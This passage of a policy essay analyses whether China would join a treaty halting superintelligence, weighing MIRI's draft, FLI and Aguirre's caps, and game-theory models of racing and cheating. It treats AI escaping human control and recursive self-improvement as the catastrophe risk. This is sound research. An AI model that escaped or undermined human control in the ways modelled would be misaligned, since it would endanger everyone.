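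The list of approved techniques could reveal still more. An American company would have to get a secret method onto the list before using it in a monitored run. The draft does not specify who could read the list or how detailed it would be. If it were detailed and open to Chinese developers, they could use the same method. If the company kept the method off the list, it could not use the method in large runs itself.

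Knowledge of how to train frontier models would probably also fade. MIRI proposes paying for former AI developers to move into safer research, partly to make them harder for countries outside the treaty to hire. After 20 years of other work, few of them would still be good at training these models, and many would have retired. The American advantage in experience would therefore shrink even if China learned nothing.

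### Why the authors think the treaty gives up the American lead

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty gives up the American lead, even though American companies would keep the best models and, at least for a while, most of the chips. They don't explain this, but it makes sense if the lead matters mainly for what it might allow the United States to do next.

The American lead over China in AI brings yearly benefits, such as higher sales and stronger hacking tools. It also makes the United States more likely to build superintelligence first. A halt that works would preserve most of the yearly benefits at first, since the United States would still have better AI, but it would remove the second advantage because neither country would be able to build superintelligence.

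People who think winning the race to superintelligence would be enormously valuable will see a halt as a huge American concession. MIRI's researchers expect superintelligence to cause a catastrophe that would also harm the Americans who built it, so in their view winning has negative value and the United States loses nothing by giving it up. China would give up its own chance of winning, but it would also escape the danger of an American victory. IAPS sets out an argument that the United States could not win anyway, because China would sabotage its projects and Washington would back down rather than risk a world war.

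The United States would also give up some of its freedom to act. No American company now needs Beijing's permission to train a model. Under the draft, Chinese inspectors could refuse to approve any American run above 10^22 FLOP, and China would have an equal vote on changes to the rules even though it would be behind in technology.

All of this assumes that the halt holds. If it collapsed, the lead in chips would immediately matter again. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days. A country with a tenth as many would need about 19 months. A Chinese leader might therefore see the American data centres as a head start that the treaty had only suspended.

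Scher and colleagues mention several ways to reduce this danger but leave them out of the draft. Each country could install kill switches that let the other permanently disable its chips. New chips could contain locks that need regular approval from several governments, or the countries could move important data centres to third countries, which could seize them if either side left. The United States could still use its extra chips to serve more customers, but would find it much harder to use them to restart the race.

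## Whether banning only superintelligence leaves ordinary AI competition open

Nobody has built superintelligence, so a treaty that banned only superintelligence would take nothing away from China. Chinese companies could keep improving their models, and China could keep building chips, robots and software for its factories. China would be as free to close the gap with the United States as it is now, so the objection's second premise, that a halt would preserve the gap, would be false.

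This reply offers China less than it may seem to. China would be as free to compete as it is now, but it would still face American export controls, and it could fall further behind as well as catch up. Supporters have also told Washington nearly the opposite of what they tell China. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, is president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. In a statement opposing a national project to build human-level AI, he argued that controllable AI tools would "reinforce U.S leadership for generations to come". Each government can expect to win an open competition, which might even help to get a treaty signed, but at least one of them will be disappointed.

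### What the proposals would forbid

The best-known call for such a ban is the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The first to sign included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and FLI later counted more than 130,000 signatures. According to Pekingnology, the Chinese AI researcher Zeng Yi has defended the Statement, arguing that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe.

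FLI presents the Statement as a call for secure innovation rather than a slowdown, with controllable tools for health, energy and education (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*). In the same press release, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says it is not a ban in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures. The Statement sets no compute limit, provides for no inspectors and includes no test for when a developer has gone too far, so many different treaties could serve its aim. Mowshowitz, in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, reads it as ruling out any action with a substantial chance of directly bringing superintelligence about, and thinks it can be useful without asking for a particular policy.

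Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs FLI, makes a much more detailed proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He sorts AI systems by autonomy (how far they can act without supervision), generality (how many kinds of task they can handle) and intelligence (how well they do compared with human experts). AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is very intelligent but narrow, and a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. Aguirre wants companies to build many more tools like these. He uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for systems that are strong in all three properties, and he wants no one to build them until people know how to control them.

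Under Aguirre's scheme, a system strong in only one or two of the properties would need at most registration, audits and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the risks are acceptably low. A company would need approval before training full AGI, and would have to guarantee a limit on the risk of major harm before releasing it. The ban on superintelligence is a hard cap above these tiers, under which no model could use more than 10^27 FLOP in training or run at more than 10^20 operations a second. When Aguirre published the proposal in March 2025, no known model had reached the training cap, so the cap would not have forced companies to withdraw any known model.

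However, Aguirre's accounting would matter to China because it counts a model's compute toward that of any model distilled from it. Suppose a Chinese company spent 3 × 10^26 FLOP training a model on the answers of an American one that had taken 8 × 10^26. The total would be 1.1 × 10^27, so the Chinese model would be illegal even though the American one was legal. The cap is the same for everyone, but it would hamper distillation, which seems to be one way Chinese companies keep up.

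In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) calls the race to AGI a suicide race rather than an arms race, because nobody knows how to control AGI and both sides therefore lose if either one builds it. He expects the American and Chinese governments each to forbid uncontrollable AI at home out of self-interest, just as they forbid unsafe drugs and aircraft, and to go "full steam ahead" with tools that meet their safety standards. The two countries could still compete over medicine, energy, industry and even weapons, because generals also want to keep control of their weapons. They could later harmonise their rules and press other countries to follow.

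Aguirre and Tegmark would in practice forbid much more than superintelligence. Tegmark would hold back AGI until its makers could quantify the risk, as jet engine makers do, and no AI company can do that today. Some 2026 models also look strong in all three of Aguirre's properties. In the British and American tests in July, for example, the two strongest American models usually completed the attack on the simulated company network by themselves. If regulators classed such models as AGI, their makers would need guarantees that nobody knows how to give. Competition over the most capable general models would then largely stop.

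### Whether China wants what a ban would leave open

China's main AI policy promotes using AI everywhere. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" guideline in August 2025. According to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the government wants AI deeply integrated into six areas by 2027, including science, industry and public administration, with a penetration rate above 70% for smart devices and AI agents. The 2030 target is above 90%, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). The South China Morning Post noted that the guideline stops short of pursuing AGI, but saw signs of wider ambitions in its attention to foundational capabilities.

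Several Western analysts read Chinese behaviour the same way. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) disputes that the two countries are in an escalating race to AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. Harvard's D^3 Institute calls this a "diffusion-forward" strategy, a bet that AI will matter most in industries where China already has scale, such as manufacturing. Chinese companies still need good models for this strategy, but not superintelligence.

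Some Chinese companies want superintelligence. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a developer conference in Hangzhou that AGI would pave the way for superintelligence, which could produce a generation of "super scientists", according to *China lags behind US at AI frontier but could quickly catch up*. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* quotes Wu as calling superintelligence the ultimate goal, and argues that Beijing intends to pursue both AGI and wide adoption of AI. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has cited Alibaba's roadmap and its investment of more than $53 billion to argue against a moratorium, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026).

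The Alibaba announcement is good evidence about the company but weaker evidence about the Chinese state, since executives have their own reasons to sound ambitious at developer conferences. By Brookings' count, four American companies have announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026 alone, about twelve times the sum in Alibaba's announcement. The American Enterprise Institute was warning against a halt by the United States acting alone, and that warning doesn't address whether China would join a mutual halt.

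The evidence suggests that Beijing cares more about applications than about superintelligence, so it would give up little today under a ban on superintelligence alone. Its priorities could change, however. Brookings attributes this focus partly to constraints on the industry, and the shortage of chips is presumably the main one. Companies that lack the chips to pursue AGI now may start when chips become plentiful. A Chinese leader who expected a treaty to last 30 years would have to consider what China might want in the 2030s.

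### Finding where ordinary AI ends

Superintelligence doesn't exist, which makes a ban on it easy to sign but would leave inspectors with no example to compare a new model with. FLI has used two definitions. The preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, while Hardin's press release requires only that they outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A model that beat everyone at 60% of tasks would be superintelligent under the press release but not under the preamble. Choosing one definition would not settle much, because the US and China would still have to agree on which tasks to include and how to score them.

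Aguirre admits that no existing definition of AGI would get everyone to agree on whether it had arrived. His three properties don't fully solve this, because greatly strengthening one of them in a system tends to strengthen the others. For instance, it may be difficult to build a very capable general model that nobody can easily make autonomous.

He therefore relies on the compute cap as a backstop, because inspectors can count operations. But compute is only a proxy for ability, which is itself only a proxy for danger. The cap would also have to fall as algorithms improved. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assume, holding the permitted level of ability constant would mean cutting the cap from 10^27 to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP within four years, which is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took. Aguirre would allow a new international agency to lower the cap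 when necessary. A treaty that left ordinary AI alone when Beijing signed it would then restrict more of it every year.

Under Tegmark's approach, every developer has to prove that its system is controllable, so regulators never need to decide whether it is superintelligent. But each country's own regulators would judge the proof, at least at first. An American regulator might be generous to an American company whose Chinese rival was six months behind, and China would have no way to check the decision. The leading state would also be the first to build a system whose compliance is disputed, so the first big argument would probably be over an American model, with China wanting a strict reading of the rules and the United States a loose one.

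### Competition that leads towards the line

Even with a clear line, companies competing over general models would keep moving towards it, and they could cover the remaining distance very quickly. Once AI systems can do AI research as well as people, they can help build their own successors. Scher and colleagues warn that this could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind a plan for slowing AI down, gives the end of 2028 as his median date for full automation of AI research.

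Suppose the United States scores 100 on some test of general ability and China scores 95, and each gains ten points a year, so China is six months behind. Suppose also that AI takes over AI research at 130 points, that progress is five times as fast after that, and that superintelligence begins at 180. The United States reaches 130 after three years. It gains another 25 points in the six months before China reaches 130, so the American lead grows from five points to 25. The United States then gets from 130 to 180 in a total of one year instead of five.

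If the ban held, the United States would stop just short of 180 and China would catch up six months later. Until then, China would be much further behind than it is today, and its rival could cross the limit within weeks. Chinese leaders might reasonably doubt that a treaty would restrain anyone in that position. The ban would have taken nothing from China when it signed, but it would not have kept the gap from widening afterward.

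Allowing only practical applications would not avoid the problem, because some practical work speeds up AI research. Chinese researchers have released AscendGYM, a benchmark for using AI to write low-level code for Huawei's AI chips. This has an obvious practical use when export controls make American chips hard to get. In *Import AI 482*, Clark writes that he thinks it will also help China with its own form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems.

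Tegmark thinks self-interest would stop the American and Chinese governments from building superintelligence. He argues in The Blaze's *MIT professor's 4 critical steps to stop AI from hijacking humanity* that neither will compete by doing something that takes power away from both countries. This is persuasive if both governments are convinced they would lose control of superintelligence. But a government that thought its own engineers could control it would still be tempted to build it, most of all when it was closest to succeeding.

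Aguirre would forbid systems that improve themselves autonomously and limit how fast any AI system could run. The speed limit is high enough that, by his own conversion, one system could use roughly 100,000 H100s, which is probably enough to automate a lot of research. His proposal would therefore depend mostly on the ban on self-improvement, which inspectors might struggle to distinguish from ordinary programming.

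Another answer is to control the speed of development as well as its end point. Under Plan A, which Kokotajlo and others published in July 2026, the United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown, and companies in several countries would keep scaling up slowly. Development would take perhaps a decade instead of a year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint regulatory regime with China the linchpin of the plan. In the example above, holding both countries to ten points a year would prevent the sudden jump in the American lead. It would also require inspectors to supervise ordinary frontier development for years, which is far more intrusive than banning superintelligence, which nobody has yet.

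### Why the argument does not fit MIRI's draft

MIRI's supporters cannot simply argue that banning only superintelligence leaves ordinary AI competition open, because the MIRI draft would stop much of that competition. Its training limit of 10^24 FLOP is less than the compute used to train models that people already use. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, for example, took about five times that much, according to Scher and colleagues' figures. A Chinese official who had heard that the treaty banned only superintelligence would have good reason to feel misled after reading the draft.

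Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly to stop before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research. They could still point out that the draft leaves room for other kinds of competition, since existing models would stay in use and work on particular applications could continue. Many of these applications need little compute. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4, which works out to roughly 10^20 FLOP, a hundredth of the level at which MIRI's monitoring begins.

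Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth if companies kept refining them without building anything bigger. If Beijing mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals, MIRI's draft would let it have much of what it wants. But the draft would not give Chinese companies a fair chance to overtake OpenAI.

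### Where to put the line

Negotiators who wanted to be fairer to China could raise MIRI's limit on training compute, but they would lose safety in exactly the same proportion. The wait before a legal model could match the largest existing one, calculated earlier for MIRI's limit, is t years. It depends on the old model's compute F, the legal limit L and the yearly gain from better algorithms g:

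t = ln(F/L) / ln g

China must wait t years before it can legally match the largest American model, and people worried about superintelligence get the same t years in which the limit keeps new models from surpassing the largest existing one. With F at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a threefold yearly gain (g = 3), raising the limit from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP would cut t from 5.7 years to 3.6, and raising it to 10^26 would cut t to 1.5. Restricting research would lower g and lengthen t.

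The earlier example, in which the United States starts at 100 points and China at 95, shows how the position of the line affects the gap and the danger of a breakout:

| Position of the line | American lead of five points | Time the United States would need to reach superintelligence after a breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Below today's models, which stay in use | Remains | 4 years |
| At today's best models (100 points) | Gone after six months | 4 years |
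| Just short of automated AI research (130 points) | Gone after three and a half years | 1 year |

A compute limit below the level of today's models, as in MIRI's draft, is the hardest on China and leaves the most room for error. It does not make the breakout time longer than a limit at today's level would, because the United States would keep its old models either way and could start from those. The lower limit does give extra protection against better algorithms and inaccurate counting. A company that secretly used ten times the compute MIRI's draft allows would still have used only a fiftieth of the compute behind the largest models of 2025.

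If the limit were set at the compute used for today's best models, China could start catching up immediately, provided it had the chips. However, new models could surpass today's as soon as algorithms improved, without using more compute. Aguirre's cap is close to this level, at twice the compute of the largest training run known in 2025, though American companies may have exceeded it since.

Putting the line just short of automated AI research would leave ordinary competition most open. China would have a chance to overtake the United States, but the United States would also have three more years to improve in the example, and China would reach parity later than with a line at today's models. The actual competition might last only about two years if Kokotajlo's median date is right. The supporter of a pause in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* suggests building the systems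 needed for a halt now and agreeing on a red line that would trigger it. Inspectors would have to test models to tell when they reached that line, with little room for error. If the line were ten points too high, at 140, the United States could already be using AI to do its AI research and would be less than ten months from superintelligence.

The middle position looks the most promising for a deal with China, because it removes the American lead in models soonest and keeps the long breakout time. To keep it safe, the two governments would have to lower the limit every year or accept research restrictions like those in MIRI's draft.

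## When a trailing state gains from stopping and when it loses

The objection's third premise is that Beijing would lose more from a preserved gap than it would gain from a halt. Whether that is true depends mostly on what Chinese leaders think would happen without a halt. A state that expects to lose a race to superintelligence may be better off if everyone stops, even if it stays in second place, but it would be giving up much more if it expected to catch up.

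Several researchers have studied this choice with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The model that most directly covers a leading and a trailing state comes from Roussel and colleagues, in a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. Aguirre and one other co-author are affiliated with FLI, which campaigns for a ban. The result looks discouraging for hopes that the trailing state will stop, largely because the model doesn't include a true halt.

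### How the model works

Each state chooses once, either to race or to pause, and five numbers determine which choice is better for it.

The first two are the capability gap Δ, which combines things like computing power and research progress, and the technological uncertainty σ, which reflects how little anyone knows about what building superintelligence would take. If both states make the same choice, the leading state wins with probability

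P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

The slightest lead guarantees victory when σ is close to zero, but each side has a nearly even chance of winning when σ is large. Neither σ nor Δ, the size of the lead, has a unit, so nobody can convert a lead of six months into a value of Δ.

The third number is the safety level s, the probability that the winner keeps control of what it builds. A state that pauses has s = 1, and a state that races has s = 0.85, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, including the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. It is a reasonable guess given those surveys, but none of them produced that number.

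The last two numbers, W and C, determine what each outcome is worth to a state. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing, and at W = 0 it does as well as the winner. If the winner loses control, the catastrophe is worth −C to both states. (This is not the earlier C, which stood for compensation.) With W = 1 and C = 2, the catastrophe is twice as far below losing as winning is above it.

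A state that races takes more risk but also moves faster. If its rival is pausing, racing multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. Roussel and colleagues then work out how large C has to be before a state would rather pause than race, given that its rival is pausing:

- Leading state: C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1
- Trailing state: C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1

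The two thresholds differ only in the last factor, which is the rival's chance of winning.

### What the numbers give

If s = 0.85, σ = 0.2, W = 1 and the gap is 0.2, the leading state has a 73% chance of winning whether both states race or both pause. The first two factors multiply to 3.52, so the threshold is 3.52 × 0.27 − 1, or about −0.05, for the leading state and 3.52 × 0.73 − 1, or about 1.57, for the trailing state.

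The leading state therefore pauses at any non-negative C, even if it thinks a catastrophe would be no worse than losing. It already has a 73% chance of winning. Racing against a paused rival would raise that to 85%, but it would lose control in 15% of those victories, leaving a 72% chance of winning safely. The trailing state gains more from racing, which raises its chance of winning from 27% to 44%. That is worth the danger unless a catastrophe is at least 1.57 times as bad as winning is good.

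There are two more thresholds for a state whose rival is racing. With the same numbers, the leading state would pause anyway once C reached 0.70, and the trailing state once C reached 3.63. Together, the four thresholds determine what happens as the perceived cost of a catastrophe rises:

| Cost of lost control (C) | Leading state | Trailing state | Name in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | Races | Races | Preemption |
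| 0.70 to 1.57 | Pauses | Races | Subversion |
| Above 1.57 | Pauses | Pauses | Safe Harmony |

The fourth outcome, Trust, appears when the two states are closely matched, so it doesn't occur at this gap. At a gap of zero and C between about 0.8 and 2.2, each state would pause if it expected the other to pause and race otherwise, so the result depends on whether they trust each other.

A threshold of 1.57 isn't very high. If the catastrophe is human extinction, a trailing state would race only if it thought victory was at least nearly two-thirds as good as extinction is bad. But the threshold rises with the gap, from about 0.8 for a state level with the leader to about 2.5 for one hopelessly far behind. On this model, the further China trails, the harder it is to persuade to stop, which is consistent with the objection.

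Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see a loss of control as more damaging, which would make a mutual pause more likely. Their evidence includes open letters by researchers, polls of Americans, and new safety institutes in Britain and the United States. This shows that concern has grown mostly in the West, but in their model the trailing state is harder to persuade to pause.

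### Why the model's pause is not a halt

If both states pause, one still wins under the formulas. The trailing state gets 1 with probability 0.27 and 1 − W with probability 0.73, and there is no catastrophe because s = 1. A pause here therefore means that both states build superintelligence carefully, and the leading state usually gets there first.

Roussel and colleagues describe a pause as a temporary stop to maximise safety, so they may mean that the race would resume with the same gap after someone solves the safety problem. Some halts could end that way. But MIRI's halt might last for decades and end with a single, shared project, and neither state would win a race during that time.

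In the model with W = 1, an agreement gives the trailing state a safe contest that it will probably lose, and if it loses it gets nothing, so it is tempted to break the agreement. A true halt would instead leave it where it is now, behind a rival that does not have superintelligence.

### What a true halt is worth to the side that is behind

A small change to the model represents a true halt. Roussel and colleagues don't make this change, and the values below are illustrative. Let h be what living with the frozen gap is worth to the trailing state, on the same scale as before. If the trailing state refuses the halt, both states race, and it wins with probability q. Its expected result from the race is

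s[1 − W(1 − q)] − (1 − s)C

The first term covers the cases in which the winner, whichever state that is, keeps control, and the second covers the catastrophe. The trailing state should accept the halt if h is larger than the whole expression.

With W = 1 and C = 1, a state with a 27% chance of winning expects 0.85 × 0.27 − 0.15, or about 0.08, from the race. A state with an even chance expects about 0.28. If the frozen gap is worth 0.2 to it, the first state gains from the halt and the second loses. The table gives the value of the race for other chances of winning and for a higher cost of catastrophe:

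| Chance of winning (q) | Value of racing if C = 1 | Value of racing if C = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.07 | −0.37 |
| 27% | 0.08 | −0.22 |
| 41% | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 50% | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| 73% | 0.47 | 0.17 |

At C = 1, the trailing state should refuse a halt if it thinks its chance of winning is above 41%. At C = 3, it should accept even if it thinks its chance is 50%.

The leading state has the most to lose from stopping. With a 73% chance of winning and C = 1, it expects 0.47 from the race, so it should refuse unless a frozen lead is worth more than that. This reverses the earlier result, in which the leading state would pause at any C and the trailing state had to be persuaded. Being behind makes a state more likely to gamble against a careful rival, but also more willing to call off a race it expects to lose.

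More uncertainty makes the trailing state readier to pause in the original model, but less willing to accept a real halt. Doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2, with the gap unchanged, lowers its threshold for pausing from about 3.6 to 1.57. A real halt becomes less attractive because the same change raises the state's chance of winning a mutual race from 12% to 27%. Chinese leaders who think a six-month lead would decide the race should therefore want a halt more than those who think either side could still win.

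The value of a frozen gap to China, h, is probably more than 0.2. Zero on this scale means living under a rival that has superintelligence and takes everything. China's present position is far better than that, because it has nuclear weapons, a huge economy, and AI models about half a year behind the best. If h were 0.5, China should accept the halt at C = 1 unless it thought its chance of winning was above 76%. h would fall if Chinese leaders expected the United States to use its frozen lead against them for 30 years, and rise if the treaty let China catch up to a common ceiling.

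### A state that expects to catch up

A trailing state's chance of winning can also change over time. Suppose Chinese leaders think they have a 27% chance of winning if the race ends in 2028 but a 50% chance if it lasts until the late 2030s, when China might have enough chips of its own. In the example with C = 1 and h = 0.2, they should sign if they expect superintelligence soon and refuse if they expect it later.

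This could lead the two governments to disagree about when to halt, even if both wanted to. A trailing state that is catching up would prefer to wait until it has drawn level, and the leading state would prefer to stop while it is still ahead. Each might then suspect the other of proposing a date more for advantage than for safety. But waiting is only worthwhile for the trailing state if it is confident that nobody will build superintelligence in the meantime.

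The models mostly leave this out. Roussel and colleagues list it as a limitation, since the states in their model choose once and never reconsider. They expect that in a longer game, a state would pause until the benefit of further safety work fell below the benefit of getting ahead of its rival.

### Wanting a halt and keeping to it

A trailing state could prefer a halt to a race and still be tempted to cheat. This happens in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither defected. In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma.

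Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, a rival would have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. Losing control of something that could defeat every army would also be a disaster for the country that built it. Whoever controlled it could also seize power at home. They present this last danger as a threat to American democracy, but the Chinese Communist Party presumably wouldn't want a small group of engineers to be able to overthrow it either.

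In Katzke and Futerman's example of a trust dilemma, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability t, holding back is worth 10t and racing is worth 2t + (1 − t), or t + 1. Holding back is better when t is above 1/9, so each state needs to be only about 11% sure that the other will hold back. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

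But their payoffs are the same for both sides. Suppose a mutual halt is worth only 3 points to the trailing state, because it would remain behind, and everything else stays the same. It would then need to be at least 50% sure that the leading state was complying. The less a halt is worth to the trailing state, the more confidence it needs, and so the better the inspections have to be. If the halt were worth less than 2 points, even perfect inspections wouldn't be enough, because racing alone would be worth more.

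*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, models a true halt in which nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence. It responds to two people who think a treaty would fail. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that breaking out of one would be too easy and too tempting. Hunter Ash argued that a state that holds back can't retaliate if its rival secretly builds a controllable superintelligence, so deterrence works only if the chance of doom is well above 50%.

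The post compares racing alone with holding back, which is worth zero. If victory is worth V and doom is worth −D, racing alone is worse than holding back when the chance of doom exceeds V/(V + D). If doom is as bad as victory is good, this threshold is Ash's 50%. It falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it's 99 times as bad. Below the threshold, the race is still a prisoner's dilemma.

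The threshold doesn't depend on who is ahead, because a state that races alone has nobody to beat. But the leading state may still refuse to sign the agreement. According to the post, a state that expects to win can prefer a race to a mutual pause when the chance of doom is low enough. In the post's model, losing is as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad as losing and the favourite has a 73% chance of winning, the favourite prefers the race when the chance of doom is below about 5%, while the underdog never prefers it.

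However, the post treats the absence of superintelligence as equally good for both sides, which ignores the frozen gap. Including the gap makes cheating more tempting for the trailing state. In the adapted version of Roussel's model, racing alone during a true halt is worth s − (1 − s)C, because the cheater is certain to win. With a 15% chance of catastrophe, a trailing state that values the frozen gap at 0.2 would be tempted to cheat if C was below 4.3, while a leading state that values its frozen lead at 0.5 would be tempted only if C was below 2.3.

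Over a wide range of C, from about 0.2 to 4.3, a trailing state with a 27% chance of winning would rather sign than race, but would also rather cheat than comply. China could therefore sincerely want a treaty and still need monitoring. Inspections help in this range because they turn secret cheating into an open race, which the trailing state expects to lose.

### Other models of the race

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have put the same problem in a simpler form. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one. The first country to reach AGI gets A, the other gets B, and both pay a cost c if either accelerated. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a probability x of getting there first, where x is less than a half.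 The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. For example, if the winner gets 10, the loser gets 2 and the slower country has a 30% chance of winning, the gain is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. If c is below 1.6, both countries accelerate. If c is above 1.6, both could stay at the normal pace, but each would still accelerate if it expected the other to.

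Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with many rounds, in which AI yields a small return each round until someone reaches AGI. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is far away, because these ordinary returns matter more. Suppose accelerating alone offers a net gain of 0.6 once AGI arrives. If there is a 50% chance of AGI each round, restraint has to yield 0.6 more per round than acceleration. If the chance is 10%, it has to yield only about 0.07 more. This is mildly encouraging for a country like China, whose official policy puts so much weight on applications. It also means waiting until superintelligence is close would make an agreement harder.

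We can learn little about a trailing state from this model, since the two countries are identical and have equal chances whenever they choose the same pace. It doesn't represent a true halt either, because one country always reaches AGI eventually. Abraham and colleagues list unequal payoffs as a possible extension, along with a second-mover advantage, in which the country behind benefits from the leader's work. If China could easily copy whatever America built, both losing the race and staying in it would hurt China less.

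A trailing state might also try to sabotage the leader. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They compare it to nuclear deterrence because any state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect rivals to sabotage its project. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China and finds that they end up sabotaging each other, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. The possibility of preemptive strikes makes this outcome worse. But when Root adds dangers that build up over time to the model, such as misuse and misaligned AI, cooperation can become possible.

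Sabotage is a poor substitute for a halt if it only stops the leader for a while. In the example with a 27% chance of winning, the trailing state gets 0.2 from a halt and 0.08 from a race. If sabotage works half the time and the race continues otherwise, the trailing state averages 0.14, before counting losses from retaliation. Sabotage would be better than a halt only if it set the United States back far enough for China to draw level or take the lead.

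The threat of attack might not work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that it isn't credible because neither country has a strong enough means of attack short of nuclear weapons. If Beijing shared that view, it would have fewer ways to avoid losing and more reason to negotiate. But it might still attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which trailing states regularly turned to direct military conflict.

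### How bad it would be to lose

These calculations mostly use W = 1, so the loser of a safe race gets nothing. The political scientist James Fearon gives reasons to doubt this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that AGI would not let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike or block every missile fired in return. The attacker could never test its plan realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, or find other ways to deliver them. Even a country with a massive economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear power.

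If Fearon is right, W is below 1 for China. In the original model, this makes a mutual pause easier, because there is less to gain by cheating. With W = 0.5, the trailing state's threshold falls from 1.57 to about 0.3. But a lower W also makes the race less frightening, which makes a true halt less attractive to the trailing state. At W = 0.5, C = 1 and a 27% chance of winning, the race is worth 0.39 to the trailing state instead of 0.08, so it would no longer prefer a frozen gap worth 0.2.

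Whether a lower W weakens China's case for a halt depends on why W is lower. If China would survive an American victory only because of its nuclear weapons, its situation afterward might be much like its situation under a halt. Both would then be worth about 0.5, and China should still accept the halt rather than take a 15% risk of catastrophe. But if China expected to share in American medicines and cheap energy, it would lose those benefits under a halt. A government that trusted the United States to share would have less reason to stop the race, although it would presumably also worry less about an American lead.

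In the same volume, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. Chinese leaders who feared a disarming strike would act as if W were 1, even if Fearon had shown that no such strike was possible.

### MIRI's reply from shared danger

MIRI's supporters can answer the objection without estimating anyone's chance of winning. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that no country would reject a ban if it understood the threat, because nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence, so building one would be suicide, and leaders don't want to die. North Korea broke international rules to get nuclear weapons, but it hasn't used them to start a war it could not survive.

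The mathematics supports this reply if its premise is true. When catastrophe is certain, s is zero and the race is worth −C to everyone, regardless of the gap or anyone's chance of winning. A much lower risk would also be enough to justify stopping. With W = 1 and C = 1, a state with an even chance of winning should accept a frozen gap worth 0.2 to it if it puts the risk of catastrophe above 20%. For a state with a 27% chance of winning, the threshold is a little over 5%.

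*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* concedes that a reckless government might go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. This concedes too much for a trailing state, because the 95% is the chance that whoever builds superintelligence keeps control of it. A state with a 27% chance of winning has only about a 26% chance of getting the wealth and power, but still faces the full 5% chance of death. In the example with C = 1, such a state is almost indifferent between the race and the halt, and any C above about 1.1 would make it prefer the halt.

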